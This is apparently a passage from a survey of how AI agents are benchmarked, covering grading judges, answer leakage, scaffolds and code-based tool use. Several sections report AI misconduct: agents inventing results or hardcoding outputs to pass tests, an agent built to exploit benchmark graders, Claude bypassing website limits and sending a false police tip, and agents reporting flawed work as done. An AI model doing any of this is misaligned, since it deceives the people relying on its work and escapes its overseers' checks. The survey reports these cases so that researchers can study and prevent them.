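| Time | Message colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes | 0.0% | Not tested |

GPT-5's overall score, which also covers the two sets of altered scenarios, was 42.1%. GPT-5 is still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, but the leaderboard is a poor guide to what current models can do because its newest entry is from 30 September 2025 and developers submit their own scores.

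*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent single-attempt averages on Gaia2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.6% on search and 83.2% on 95 of the 160 execution scenarios. Muse Glimmer-30B, a much smaller model from Meta, scored 91.4% and 86.1%. Agents can now do most of the searching and straightforward updating in Gaia2, but ambiguous requests remain harder.

GPT-5 scored zero on the time scenarios partly because it took so long to think. In the cab task, an agent has to place the order between 175 and 205 seconds after messaging the colleagues. When the researchers stopped the clock while the model was thinking, GPT-5's score on these scenarios rose to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. A benchmark without a running clock would not have revealed this weakness. Even with the clock stopped, both models failed most of the scenarios.

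### EverydayBench: a fixed standard for open requests

Gaia2's verifier needs one correct set of changes, and a request to find a good backpack for under $75 doesn't have one. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the standard a result must meet and lets the agent choose the result. The benchmark has 77 tasks on the live web, in areas such as shopping, travel, research and data work.

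At least three people agree on the success criteria for each task before any agent attempts it. Each task has 7.6 criteria on average, and some cover needs the user would not think to mention. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota should get advice on preparing for cold weather.

In one task, the agent has to search rental listings and recommend between one and three studios. Different sets of studios can pass. The benchmark checks the criteria in three ways:

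- **Fixed tests.** A program recalculates the monthly cost and the cash needed to move in, and checks both against the user's limits.
- **Comparison with cited pages.** A model reads the listing that the agent cites and decides whether it supports the stated rent and availability date. If the page does not load, the claim counts as unverified, not false.
- **Anchored rubrics.** An LLM judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. Written descriptions, or anchors, say what deserves a 1, a 3 or a 5. The judge might assess how well the recommendation explains the trade-offs between the studios.

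The judge receives the results of the fixed tests and page comparisons when it assigns these scores. The benchmark then calculates the weighted average of the scores as a percentage of the maximum. A task passes if the average is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. For example, if a task has four equally weighted parts, scores of 5, 5, 4 and 3 average 4.25 out of 5, which is exactly 85%, so the task passes. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 have the same average, but the task fails because one part scored below 3.

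A failed test or an unsupported claim does not by itself fail the task. Huang's team argues that an isolated problem, such as a page that won't load, may matter little to the overall result. This is sensible for broken links, but it also lets a recommendation with a wrong price pass if the judge considers the error minor. The judge's reliability therefore matters more here than in Gaia2, where the judge only compares pieces of text.

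### How well the judge agrees with people

Two people repeated part of the grading done by GPT-5.4, EverydayBench's judge. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises small differences less than large ones. On 90 claims and their cited pages, kappa averaged 0.709 between the judge and the people, and was 0.810 between the two people. On 72 rubric scores, the corresponding figures were 0.628 and 0.642.

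The judge agreed with people about quality scores about as much as people agreed with each other. But people agreed only moderately, so there is no firm standard for checking the rubric scores. People agreed more often about whether a page supports a claim, and the judge was clearly worse at this than a second person would have been.

Dividing the judge's work into smaller questions helped, as it did in Gaia2. When Huang and colleagues had the full system grade the same 50 runs five times, the scores for a run typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. With one general prompt for an overall score, they varied by 4.5 points.

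The team also planted 472 errors in agents' results, such as altered prices and citations of the wrong page. The full system caught 90.7% of them, compared with 80.7% for the single prompt. It was weakest on altered values, missing about one in seven. It also wrongly flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims.

A judge may also favour models from its own family. The judge here, GPT-5.4, comes from OpenAI, and the benchmark tests many OpenAI models. The two systems that share first place use Claude models from Anthropic, so any such bias was not strong enough to put an OpenAI model first, but it could still affect lower rankings.

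### Scores that fall as the web changes

EverydayBench compares claims with the cited pages as they are on the day of grading. To see how much the date matters, the team graded the same set of results three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days.

The agents' work was the same, but prices and availability had changed on the pages they cited. Huang's team considers the lower scores appropriate, because an outdated recommendation is less useful to someone who acts on it. That is true for someone who reads the recommendation a month later, but it unfairly penalizes agents whose recommendations were correct when the user received them. It also means that scores are comparable only if the graders work at the same time.

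Grading promptly avoids most of the problem. When the team reran three agents 30 days later and graded the new results immediately, average scores showed no general decline and the agents' ranking stayed the same.

A 7.6-point drop in the average score could cause a much larger drop in the share of tasks that pass. If every task lost 7.6 points, that would be equivalent to raising the pass mark from 85% to 92.6%. Across the 19 systems in the main comparison, raising the pass mark to just 90% cuts the share of passing runs from 31.7% to 18.4%.

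Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had the best strict pass rate in EverydayBench, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). This rate depends heavily on the pass mark. Opus 5.5 would pass 85.7% of the tasks with a mark of 75%, but only 11.7% with a mark of 95%. The order of the systems changes little between pass marks of 75% and 90%, so the ranking is more informative than the claim that the best agents complete about half of such work.

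The strongest systems mostly lost points through small deductions. Their most common research error was claiming more than the cited page supported. For example, when asked how a bookstore could grow its newsletter, Opus 5.5 proposed rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the public mention.

Other omissions were more serious. A user planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, as a short-term rental and wanted a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but did not look up the local rules, which could have ruled out the plan. Grading against an answer key would probably not reveal this omission, since every fact in the reply could be correct.

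### What each method gives up

Gaia2 trades some realism for a test in which every agent gets the same phone and only the free text needs a judge. A language model wrote most of the personal content on the phones, and the apps are sometimes inconsistent with each other. For example, the time of a message may conflict with the owner's calendar.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge with a program that compares the final database with the correct one, so the same result always gets the same grade. An agent can also correct a mistake without penalty if the final state is right. The 323 tasks take place in imitations of a game, a music service and a meeting service from the Chinese company Tencent. The best model, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8%.

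E-Bench's data and tasks are synthetic, and its grading method works only when the whole result is in the database. It could check whether a meeting has the right room and participants, but not whether the invitation is polite. Tencent has kept the tasks private to prevent developers from training on them, so outsiders cannot check the answer key as they did with GAIA.

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), or Toolathlon, uses programs to check work across 32 applications and 604 tools. The best model at its launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. Such programs can grade without a judge's opinion, but someone has to write and test them. According to *MCP-Atlas* (2026), the work of writing tasks and custom checks had kept similar earlier benchmarks below 250 tasks.

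MCP-Atlas reaches 1,000 tasks by relying partly on a judging model for grading. Its agents use 220 tools on 36 real servers, which they reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. Each task lists the separate facts that a correct answer must contain, and the judge helps decide which of them appear. An answer with three facts out of four earns partial credit. This takes less work than writing a full program for each task, but the facts must be known in advance, so it suits a question with a long answer better than a request for a holiday plan. Zheng's team adds that benchmarks on real servers are hard to reset, which makes it difficult to repeat tasks that change something.

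EverydayBench is the least repeatable because its evidence can change between gradings, and it relies on a judge for every final score. These tradeoffs allow it to test requests much closer to the ones people actually make.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that more fixed checks would not make grades more accurate. Its agents research a topic on the live web and turn their findings into a document, slide deck or spreadsheet. For each of the 110 tasks, a program combines fixed checks, such as whether a heading is bold, with a model's judgement of things like whether an image suits the topic. Experts spent an estimated 9 to 18 hours creating each task. The best agent fully completed fewer than 3% of the tasks, although it passed many of the individual steps.

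An expert then reviewed 100 grading decisions and agreed with 82%, for a kappa of 0.64. In a separate sample of 100 decisions that relied entirely on models, agreement was 89% and kappa was 0.69. These samples are too small to show that the models graded better than the fixed checks, but nothing in them suggests that the models graded worse. Fixed checks can also contain mistakes. Claude Code wrote the first draft of each grading program, and every draft had errors that people had to find. Any error left in a program recurs on every run, so getting the same grade each time doesn't show that the grade is correct.

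## How scores are inflated and what the live web does to a test

Even with an accurate grader, a score can be too high because an agent can give the right answer without doing the work the question was meant to require. The model may have learned the answer in training, or the agent may have come across the benchmark's answers while searching the web. Both are forms of contamination, in which the tested system had access to the answers. Some grading software also passes agents that have not done the task at all.

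Tests on the live web also have problems because pages change between tests, and an agent with a browser can change things on other people's websites.

### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on text from much of the public web, where many benchmarks and their answers are posted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 warns that a model may then recall a memorised example instead of working out the answer. Anthropic tries to prevent this, but concedes that "decontamination is not an exact science". Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on problems from a 2025 high-school mathematics competition, and Anthropic is concerned that contamination may have inflated that score.

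Benchmark makers often put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. This works only if every copy of the benchmark contains the string. *Search-Time Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that other users had removed it from some copies on Hugging Face.

Withholding the answers is a stronger protection. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its results for Claude Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It had published scores on the public test puzzles and stated that it had trained only on the separate training puzzles, but according to the correction in its *System Card* (2025), it had trained on both. It replaced the scores with results from a semi-private set that it had not used in training; without that set, nobody could have known how much of the score came from memory.

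GAIA also withholds its test set answers. But many published GAIA scores, including those from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, come from questions whose answers are public, and any developer could have included those answers in training by accident.

Nobody has measured how many of the BrowseComp answers that models give without tools come from leaks, so it is hard to say how much leaks raise scores on search benchmarks.

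### Answers found during the test

An agent can also find a benchmark's answers online during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this from contamination of the training data, because it can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model. Writing questions about recent events therefore prevents a model from recalling the answers from training, but an agent can still look them up once they are published.

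Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, measured how often this happens. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks and logged every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if the address of any source indicated a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Content | Share of questions contaminated, across the three agents |
|---|---|---|
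| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 difficult questions written by experts | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 1.9% to 4.2% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents were more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the rest, one by over 10 points and the other by about 20. Those questions might have been easier, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

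A drop of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall score by only about half a point, which matters mainly when two systems are nearly tied. Han and colleagues cite two OpenAI models that were 2.2 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam as an example of a narrow lead.

The true effect could be larger, because the team's method could not detect answers on blogs, in papers or on other sites. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower when the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. This could be because newer pages leaked answers or because they contained legitimate evidence. The rates also may not apply to other products, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

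Han's team recommends testing search agents on benchmarks designed for search, such as BrowseComp, but those can leak too. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after an improved detection system found more runs that reached the answer in an unintended way.

The system found three more such runs for the best single-agent version. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The system found 11 such runs for a multi-agent version. This time Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 questions. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

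Anthropic made the same kind of correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system again flagged 11 runs by the multi-agent version, and five of the answers were still correct after a second attempt. Across the two models, the agents could answer 13 of the 22 flagged questions without the leak. This suggests that marking every flagged run as wrong lowers a score slightly too much.

An agent that finds a leaked answer does not always use it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports eight cases in which agents came across the correct answer to a task on AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web tasks. The answers were in copies of the dataset on Hugging Face or in research papers. In two of the three examples described in detail, the agent continued the task without using the answer. In the third, the agent recognised that the dataset was for testing AI agents.

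These studies suggest that leaks found during a search usually raise scores by less than one percentage point. But the studies counted only the leaks they could detect, and Anthropic had to correct its scores because its first detection system missed some. Partial leaks are even harder to find. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that an agent may retrieve information about a benchmark, or the context of a question, without finding the answer.

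### Passing without doing the task

An agent may not need the answers to score well if the grading software has a weakness. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that Berkeley researchers built to exploit eight agent benchmarks. The agent scored about 98% on GAIA and 100% on six others without solving any tasks.

The audit shows that a high score is not enough to prove that an agent did the work, so readers also need to know how the testers ran the benchmark. It does not show that any system on a leaderboard cheated. The Berkeley agent existed only to exploit the benchmarks, and an agent trying to answer GAIA's questions may never encounter the same weaknesses.

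Ordinary agents sometimes take shortcuts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that on CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce published research results by running the original code, some agents guessed the results or put invented values in a file after the code failed to run. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, some agents wrote plausible fixed values into their programs to pass the tests. The paper does not estimate how much these shortcuts raised scores.

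### How benchmark makers can protect a test

If the answers are private, an agent cannot find them online or read them from the test files. Keeping them private is probably the best protection for questions with short answers, but it makes mistakes in the answer key harder to find. Outsiders can check the answers in GAIA's validation set, for example, but not those in its test set. Private answers can also leak over time, since anyone who can see the questions can work out the answers and publish them.

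Testers can also keep the agent away from the grader so that it cannot read the answer key or change the scoring rules. The leaderboard's software copies the task and its files into a separate environment, usually a container or a virtual machine, where the agent works. The agent returns its answer, and a program outside that environment compares it with the correct one.

Separating the agent from the grader is harder when the grader has to inspect something the agent has changed, such as a database or program files. Slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* list a problem of this kind in SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark in which an agent could modify the test cases. Separation also doesn't prevent agents from finding answers on the web. The eight AssistantBench cases occurred even though the leaderboard's software kept the agents apart from the grader.

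Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help benchmark makers find such problems before publishing a test. It covers whether an agent needs the intended ability to pass, whether a pass means that the agent completed the task, and whether the makers disclose known weaknesses. More than half of the benchmarks they examined had implementation flaws, and 80% did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design and implementation.

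Some of these flaws are easy to test for. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing and others by listing every possible answer. Benchmark makers can find such flaws by running one program that does nothing and another that gives every answer, then checking whether either scores above zero. The list also includes outdated reference solutions in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An outdated solution can make a capable agent fail, so using the checklist will not always lower scores.

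### Reading the logs

Private answers and separate graders can prevent some kinds of cheating, but testers still have to examine the logs to find out what the agents did. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reviewed 1,634 trajectories from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench, covering 36 combinations of a model and a scaffold. That was too much for people to read, so the review used Docent, a tool in which a language model, in this case GPT-5, checks each trajectory against written criteria. The criteria covered shortcuts, violated instructions, tool errors and technical obstacles, as well as whether agents checked their results or recovered from mistakes.

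People checked samples of the model's flags. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench and with all 31 flags for checking results on CORE-Bench. These samples show how often a flag was right, but not how many problems the model missed. The team reported no such check for the shortcut criterion, so the eight leaks and the invented results are examples, not a reliable count.

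The most serious problem the review found was in a scaffold for τ-bench. The benchmark's official software included an agent whose prompt contained worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. By the time the team found the leak in the log review, it had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent. It discarded all the scores from those runs. The agents had not taken a shortcut, and no one could have detected the error from the final scores.

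Reviewing logs can also reveal that a score is too low. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent ran into at least one technical obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Because AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess, some models withheld correct answers when they were unsure they had enough evidence. A log review that looks only for cheating would miss these cases and bias scores downward.

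Failed attempts with the same score can also have very different consequences. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card number. In the discarded τ-bench runs, one agent charged a customer $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the budget was $1,000. The scores from those runs were worthless as a measure of ability, but the logs were still useful as a warning of what the agents might do with real money.

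The team found that agents that checked their results succeeded 13% to 87% more often, depending on the benchmark. The link remained after the team adjusted for the model and the task. This correlation doesn't prove that checking caused the success, because an agent may check its work only when the run is already going well. Testing this would require replaying runs from the same point with and without the check, which the team could not afford.

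For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic routinely blocks known sources of leaks, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript, and has people check the ones the model flags. Confirmed cases count as wrong answers. This process is sensible, but the company is checking its own product with its own model, and outsiders cannot repeat the review without the transcripts.

Han and colleagues recommend that developers publish full trajectories, or summaries when they cannot, along with the filters they used and the scores after filtering. But published logs can spread a benchmark's questions and answers to new places on the web. A developer could reduce this risk by sharing logs only with independent reviewers, although other researchers would then have to trust those reviewers.

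### Testing on real websites

None of these protections stops web pages from changing, and EverydayBench's scores fell as the pages it relied on changed. Companies also do not disclose how their search tools rank pages and may change the method at any time, so the same agent may get different evidence from one test to the next.

Testing on real websites can also affect the people who run and use them. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the model had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on the sites. The sites included government ones, according to *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (NewsRadio WFLA, 2026).

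Anthropic called the impact minimal. But Fortune reported in October 2026 that one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip was labelled as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It plans to report more often and to add to the monitoring it had already increased that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or gains internet access unexpectedly, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should help when a model is not supposed to be online, but it is less clear that the classifier would stop a model from submitting a form during a test in which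 it is supposed to use the web.

Benchmarks can leave out tasks that require posting or booking, as GAIA does, but an agent looking for a fact may still fill in a form if its browser allows it. Testers could give the agent a read-only browser, but many sites show the relevant data only after a visitor submits something.

Suspending live web access during internal tests protects other people's websites, but the company then learns less about how its models behave on the live web. Claude can still use the web when it works for customers, so unless the company can reproduce realistic websites in its tests, some problems may first appear in customers' work.

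### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

A tester can avoid most of these problems by giving the agent a fixed set of documents to search. BrowseComp-Plus does this for questions from BrowseComp, replacing the web with about 100,000 documents. These include pages that people have checked for the evidence needed to answer the questions, as well as misleading documents on related subjects, so the agent still has to choose between sources.

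Every agent searches the same documents, and nothing it does can affect a real site. The answers cannot leak through a new web page, as long as the designers have kept copies of the benchmark out of the collection.

A fixed collection of documents also lets researchers separate the agent's ability from the quality of its search tool. Changing the search service reversed the order of two models on HyperBrowseComp, but the services may have differed in how they ranked pages or in which pages they had. On BrowseComp-Plus, researchers can change the search program while keeping the documents the same. Better search programs raised accuracy substantially, and in some cases doubled it, so an agent that looks weak may just have had poor search results.

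However, a fixed collection leaves out much of what makes the web difficult. It is far smaller than the web, and the agent can rely on the evidence being somewhere in it. The agent doesn't have to deal with broken links, pages that have changed since someone last cited them, or databases that need the right filters, as in SGR-Bench. A fixed collection also can't test whether an agent finds last week's news unless someone keeps adding documents, and then scores from different dates are no longer comparable.

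BrowseComp-Plus is therefore well suited to comparing agents and search programs, but a score on it is weak evidence of how an assistant will perform on the live web. A model that learned BrowseComp's answers in training can also still recall them. A researcher can check for this by removing the supporting documents, as LiveBrowseComp did.

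## How a single agent uses code, a browser and other tools

A weak search program is only one of many things that can hold back a capable model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, describes a scaffold as three procedures around the model. *C* selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees. *U* carries out the model's output and records what happened, and *T* decides when the run ends. One step of the loop then looks like this:

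*c*ₜ = *C*(*s*ₜ),  *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*ₜ),  *s*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is everything the scaffold has stored by step *t*, *c*ₜ is the part it shows the model, and π is the model, which produces the action *a*ₜ. The loop repeats until *T*(*s*ₜ) = 1. The model appears only in the middle expression, and developers can change the rest without retraining it.

### The parts and how they fail

In practice, developers build these procedures from several pieces of software.

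| Part | What goes in | What comes out | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Instructions, tool descriptions and history | A tool call, a program or an answer | It misreads a result or picks the wrong tool |
| Tool descriptions | Each tool's name, purpose and arguments | Text that the model reads before acting | They take up too much space or omit what the tool returns |
| Executor | The model's tool call or program | A result or an error message | It receives a malformed or incomplete call |
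| Sandbox | A program and copies of the task's files | Printed output and changed files | A package is missing, or the program can reach too much |
| Browser | An address, a click or typed text | Page text, a list of page elements or a screenshot | The output leaves out something visible on the page |
| File reader | A PDF, spreadsheet or recording | Text or a table | It loses images, layout or some of the rows |
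| Context management | The full history | A shorter history | It drops a detail that the agent needs later |
| Stopping rule | The answer, step count and time used | A decision to continue or stop | It accepts unfinished work or lets a run go on too long |

Tool descriptions can use up the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, tool definitions and results can take more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads a request. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B ten simulated workplace tasks and added more and more irrelevant tools. The model used about 148,000 tokens per task with 200 tools, but with 2,000 the descriptions no longer fit and it failed every task. When the model could search for tools and call them from code, it passed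 nine of the ten tasks even with 2,000 tools.

Small details of the executor can also matter. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on programming tasks with three widely used scaffolds. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. In many of its runs, the model's response hit the length limit and OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue.

Liu and Han ran each attempt in its own container, a sandbox that keeps programs from accessing the rest of the computer, and blocked all network access except to the model. They blocked the network because, in early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix from GitHub. This broke OpenCode's search tools, which download a program the first time they run, so they had to install that program in advance.

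A browser can give the model a page in several forms. Plain text takes little compute to process but leaves out charts and layout. An accessibility tree, which screen readers for blind people also use, lists the page's buttons, fields and labels. A screenshot preserves the page's appearance, but the model has to read every number from an image and work out where to click.

Scaffolds also differ in how they handle a long history. Claude Code and OpenCode compact it automatically, while mini-SWE-agent keeps everything, so its run ends when the history no longer fits in the model's context window. Compaction lets the agent continue, but if the shorter history records that the agent found the acne trial and omits the registry number, the agent has to search for the number again.

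Many agents stop when the model judges that it has finished. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) lists two scaffolds, OpenCode and goose, that work this way and do not check the result. Mini-SWE-agent does the same but adds a step limit. Rai's experiment shows why limits are useful. In one version, a small model selected the tools in advance, and the agent could request more without limit. With 2,000 tools available, it passed four of ten tasks and averaged 223 seconds. Rai then made the agent retry with code before requesting more tools, and allowed only two requests. It passed nine tasks and averaged 16 seconds.

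### Adding up a column, with and without code

Suppose a user has five sales files and wants the total of the "sales" column across all of them. An agent that makes structured calls names a tool and its arguments in a fixed format, usually JSON:

```json
{"tool": "read_table", "arguments": {"file": "north.csv"}}
```

The scaffold runs the tool and adds the whole table to the model's context. If the agent makes one tool call per step, it needs five model calls to request the files, a sixth to send the numbers to a calculator and a seventh to write the answer. Many current models can make several tool calls at once. Such a model could request all five files together and finish in three model calls, but it would still have to copy every number into the calculator.

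With a code action, the model writes a short program instead:

```python
files = ["north.csv", "south.csv", "east.csv",
         "west.csv", "central.csv"]
total = 0
for name in files:
    rows = read_table(name)
    total += sum(row["sales"] for row in rows)
print(total)
```

The sandbox runs the program and returns one number. The model then writes the answer, for a total of two model calls. The program still calls `read_table` five times, but the tables remain in the sandbox.

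The two versions differ more in how much text the model processes than in how many calls they make. If each file takes 10,000 tokens, the seven-call version processes 200,000 tokens of file contents, because every later call includes the files that the agent has already read. Providers usually charge less for repeated text, so the cost rises less than the token count. In the code version, the model processes none of the file contents, and two calls would also be enough for 50 files.

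The model has to know what `read_table` returns before it writes the program. If the tool returns sales figures as text, the addition fails with an error, and the agent can correct the program. It is worse if the last row of a file already contains a total, because the program then counts those sales twice without an error. A model that reads the table might notice the extra row. The agent can reduce this risk by printing a few rows from each file before it calculates anything, though this takes one more model call.

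Code saves much less when the agent has to use judgement after each result. In the clinical-trial question, the agent has to read the list of trials before it can choose one, so a single program could not sensibly do the whole task.

### CodeAct and Open Deep Research

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach as CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. They argued that models had seen far more ordinary code in training than tool calls in special formats. Code also comes with loops, variables and error messages, which developers would otherwise have to build into a structured format.

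The team first tested 17 models on tasks that needed a single tool call, where loops and variables offer no advantage. For most models, code worked about as well as structured calls or better. The team then wrote 82 harder tasks that usually needed several calls to several tools, and gave each agent up to ten turns. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with plain-text commands and 52.4% with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with code and 7.6 with JSON.

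None of the open models in that test solved more than 16% of the harder tasks in any format. Code could reduce the number of steps, but it could not make up for a model's inability to plan the work.

A year later, Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) applied code actions to GAIA. OpenAI had just released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and reported that it scored 67.36% on GAIA's validation set. Hugging Face's developers gave themselves 24 hours to build an open version. Their agent wrote its actions in Python and had two main tools, a simple text-only browser and a program that converted various file types to text. Both came, with few changes, from Microsoft's Magentic-One.

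The agent scored 55.15% on the validation set, compared with about 46% for Magentic-One, the best open system until then. When the developers switched it to JSON calls, the score dropped to 33%. This 22-point gap may overstate how much code itself contributed, because the developers had built the system around code actions and do not report tuning the JSON version in their post.

Without good context management, an agent can exceed the model's token limit. In the public demo, one user received an error because the agent tried to send 419,624 tokens to a model with a limit of 128,000.

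The model had a large effect too. The leaderboard page *HF Open Deep Research* gives GAIA scores for 15 models using this scaffold, from 19.39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62.80% for GPT-5.

### Code actions with newer models

Code no longer has such a clear advantage on simple calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with JSON on 309 questions from BFCL, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of 14 models, but its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 77.0% against 78.6%.

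Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, caused most of that deficit. They often wrote the symbol for a line break as literal text, so their longer programs failed to run, and they scored 20 to 27 points lower with code. Patel and colleagues conclude that newer generations handle code better, although GPT-5.4-mini had this problem and the older GPT-5-nano did not.

Code was more useful when a task needed many similar calls. Claude Sonnet 5 could make up to 70 structured (JSON) calls in one response without omitting any. At 100 it failed every time, but it made all 100 with code. GPT-5.6 Sol made 100 structured calls successfully, so the limit depends on the model. Code also became cheaper than JSON at about 26 calls. Below that, the longer instructions for writing code cost more than the shorter output saved.

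BFCL's functions only return the arguments they receive, so this test did not show how well agents handle real results, but Rai's simulated workplace did. It had 42 tools for things like billing, calendars and customer records, and a program checked whether the data was correct after each of 119 tasks. In code mode, the agent could search for tools and run up to three programs per task. Rai tested this mode with and without a short description of what each tool returns.

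| Model | Structured calls | Code, with return descriptions | Code, without return descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With the descriptions, code also used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than structured calls. Without them, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with structured calls. An agent making structured calls sees each result before choosing its next step, but an agent writing a program has to write code that handles the results correctly before seeing them. Qwen apparently could do this without being told the format.

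Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and based the tasks on only 21 templates, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real software. But the experiment shows that a comparison between code and structured calls can give opposite results depending on a line of documentation.

Agents that already work mainly with code seem to succeed about as often when their other tools are removed. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), Patel and colleagues restricted Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in this way, and pass rates changed by less than three points.

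### Office work through screenshots

Many programs and websites have no tools that an agent can call from code, so the agent has to use the screen as a person would. Agents used to do this badly. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint.

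The agents could take screenshots, click at given coordinates, type and scroll, but could not read the files directly or get text from the page. Most tasks allowed 120 turns and up to two hours. In a simplified example, an agent has to fill in a missing total in a spreadsheet. It clicks on cell C5, types 200, presses Enter and calls a tool to finish. A program then opens the saved file and checks that C5 contains 200 and that the other cells have not changed.

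Artificial Analysis had planned to publish a benchmark but could not find fair ways to make the tasks hard enough to separate the best models. Most of the points the top models lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50 tasks.

The same models scored 2 to 3 points higher when they had code tools instead of a browser, and each attempt cost between a third and half as much. For Opus 5.5, the average cost fell from $2.90 to $0.94. On a separate set of longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files each, code tools cut GPT-6.1 Terra's costs by about 80%. Agents that can open the files therefore have little reason to work through the screen. Many websites don't offer this access, and for them the 98% figure is more relevant than the savings.

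Most of the remaining errors were reading errors. Across seven models, Artificial Analysis attributed between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points to misread values or other reading errors. Five models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

Agents rarely warned the user about these errors. Of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, 349 (87%) reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The prompt had told the agents to finish once they believed the work was complete, and an agent that has misread a 3 as an 8 has no obvious reason to doubt its result. A report of "done" therefore means only that the agent believes the work is complete, and the result can be wrong even if the agent clicked everything correctly.

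Running the task again does not reliably catch errors, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt. Using code or another method to compare the saved file with the original data would probably catch more of these errors than asking the same model to look at the same screen again.

### When extra tools help a web agent

Developers can give a browser agent tools that replace a series of clicks, such as one that searches a shop's catalogue. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested when this helps, using five models, three existing scaffolds and two benchmarks of tasks on copies of websites. People developed the tools for one scaffold, Hybrid-Agent, while language models wrote those for the other two, WALT and SkillWeaver.

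The table gives success rates on one of the benchmarks, WebArena, first without the extra tools and then with them.

| Scaffold and source of its tools | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Agent, people | 36.5% → 49.9% | 19.3% → 38.9% | 10.1% → 22.5% |
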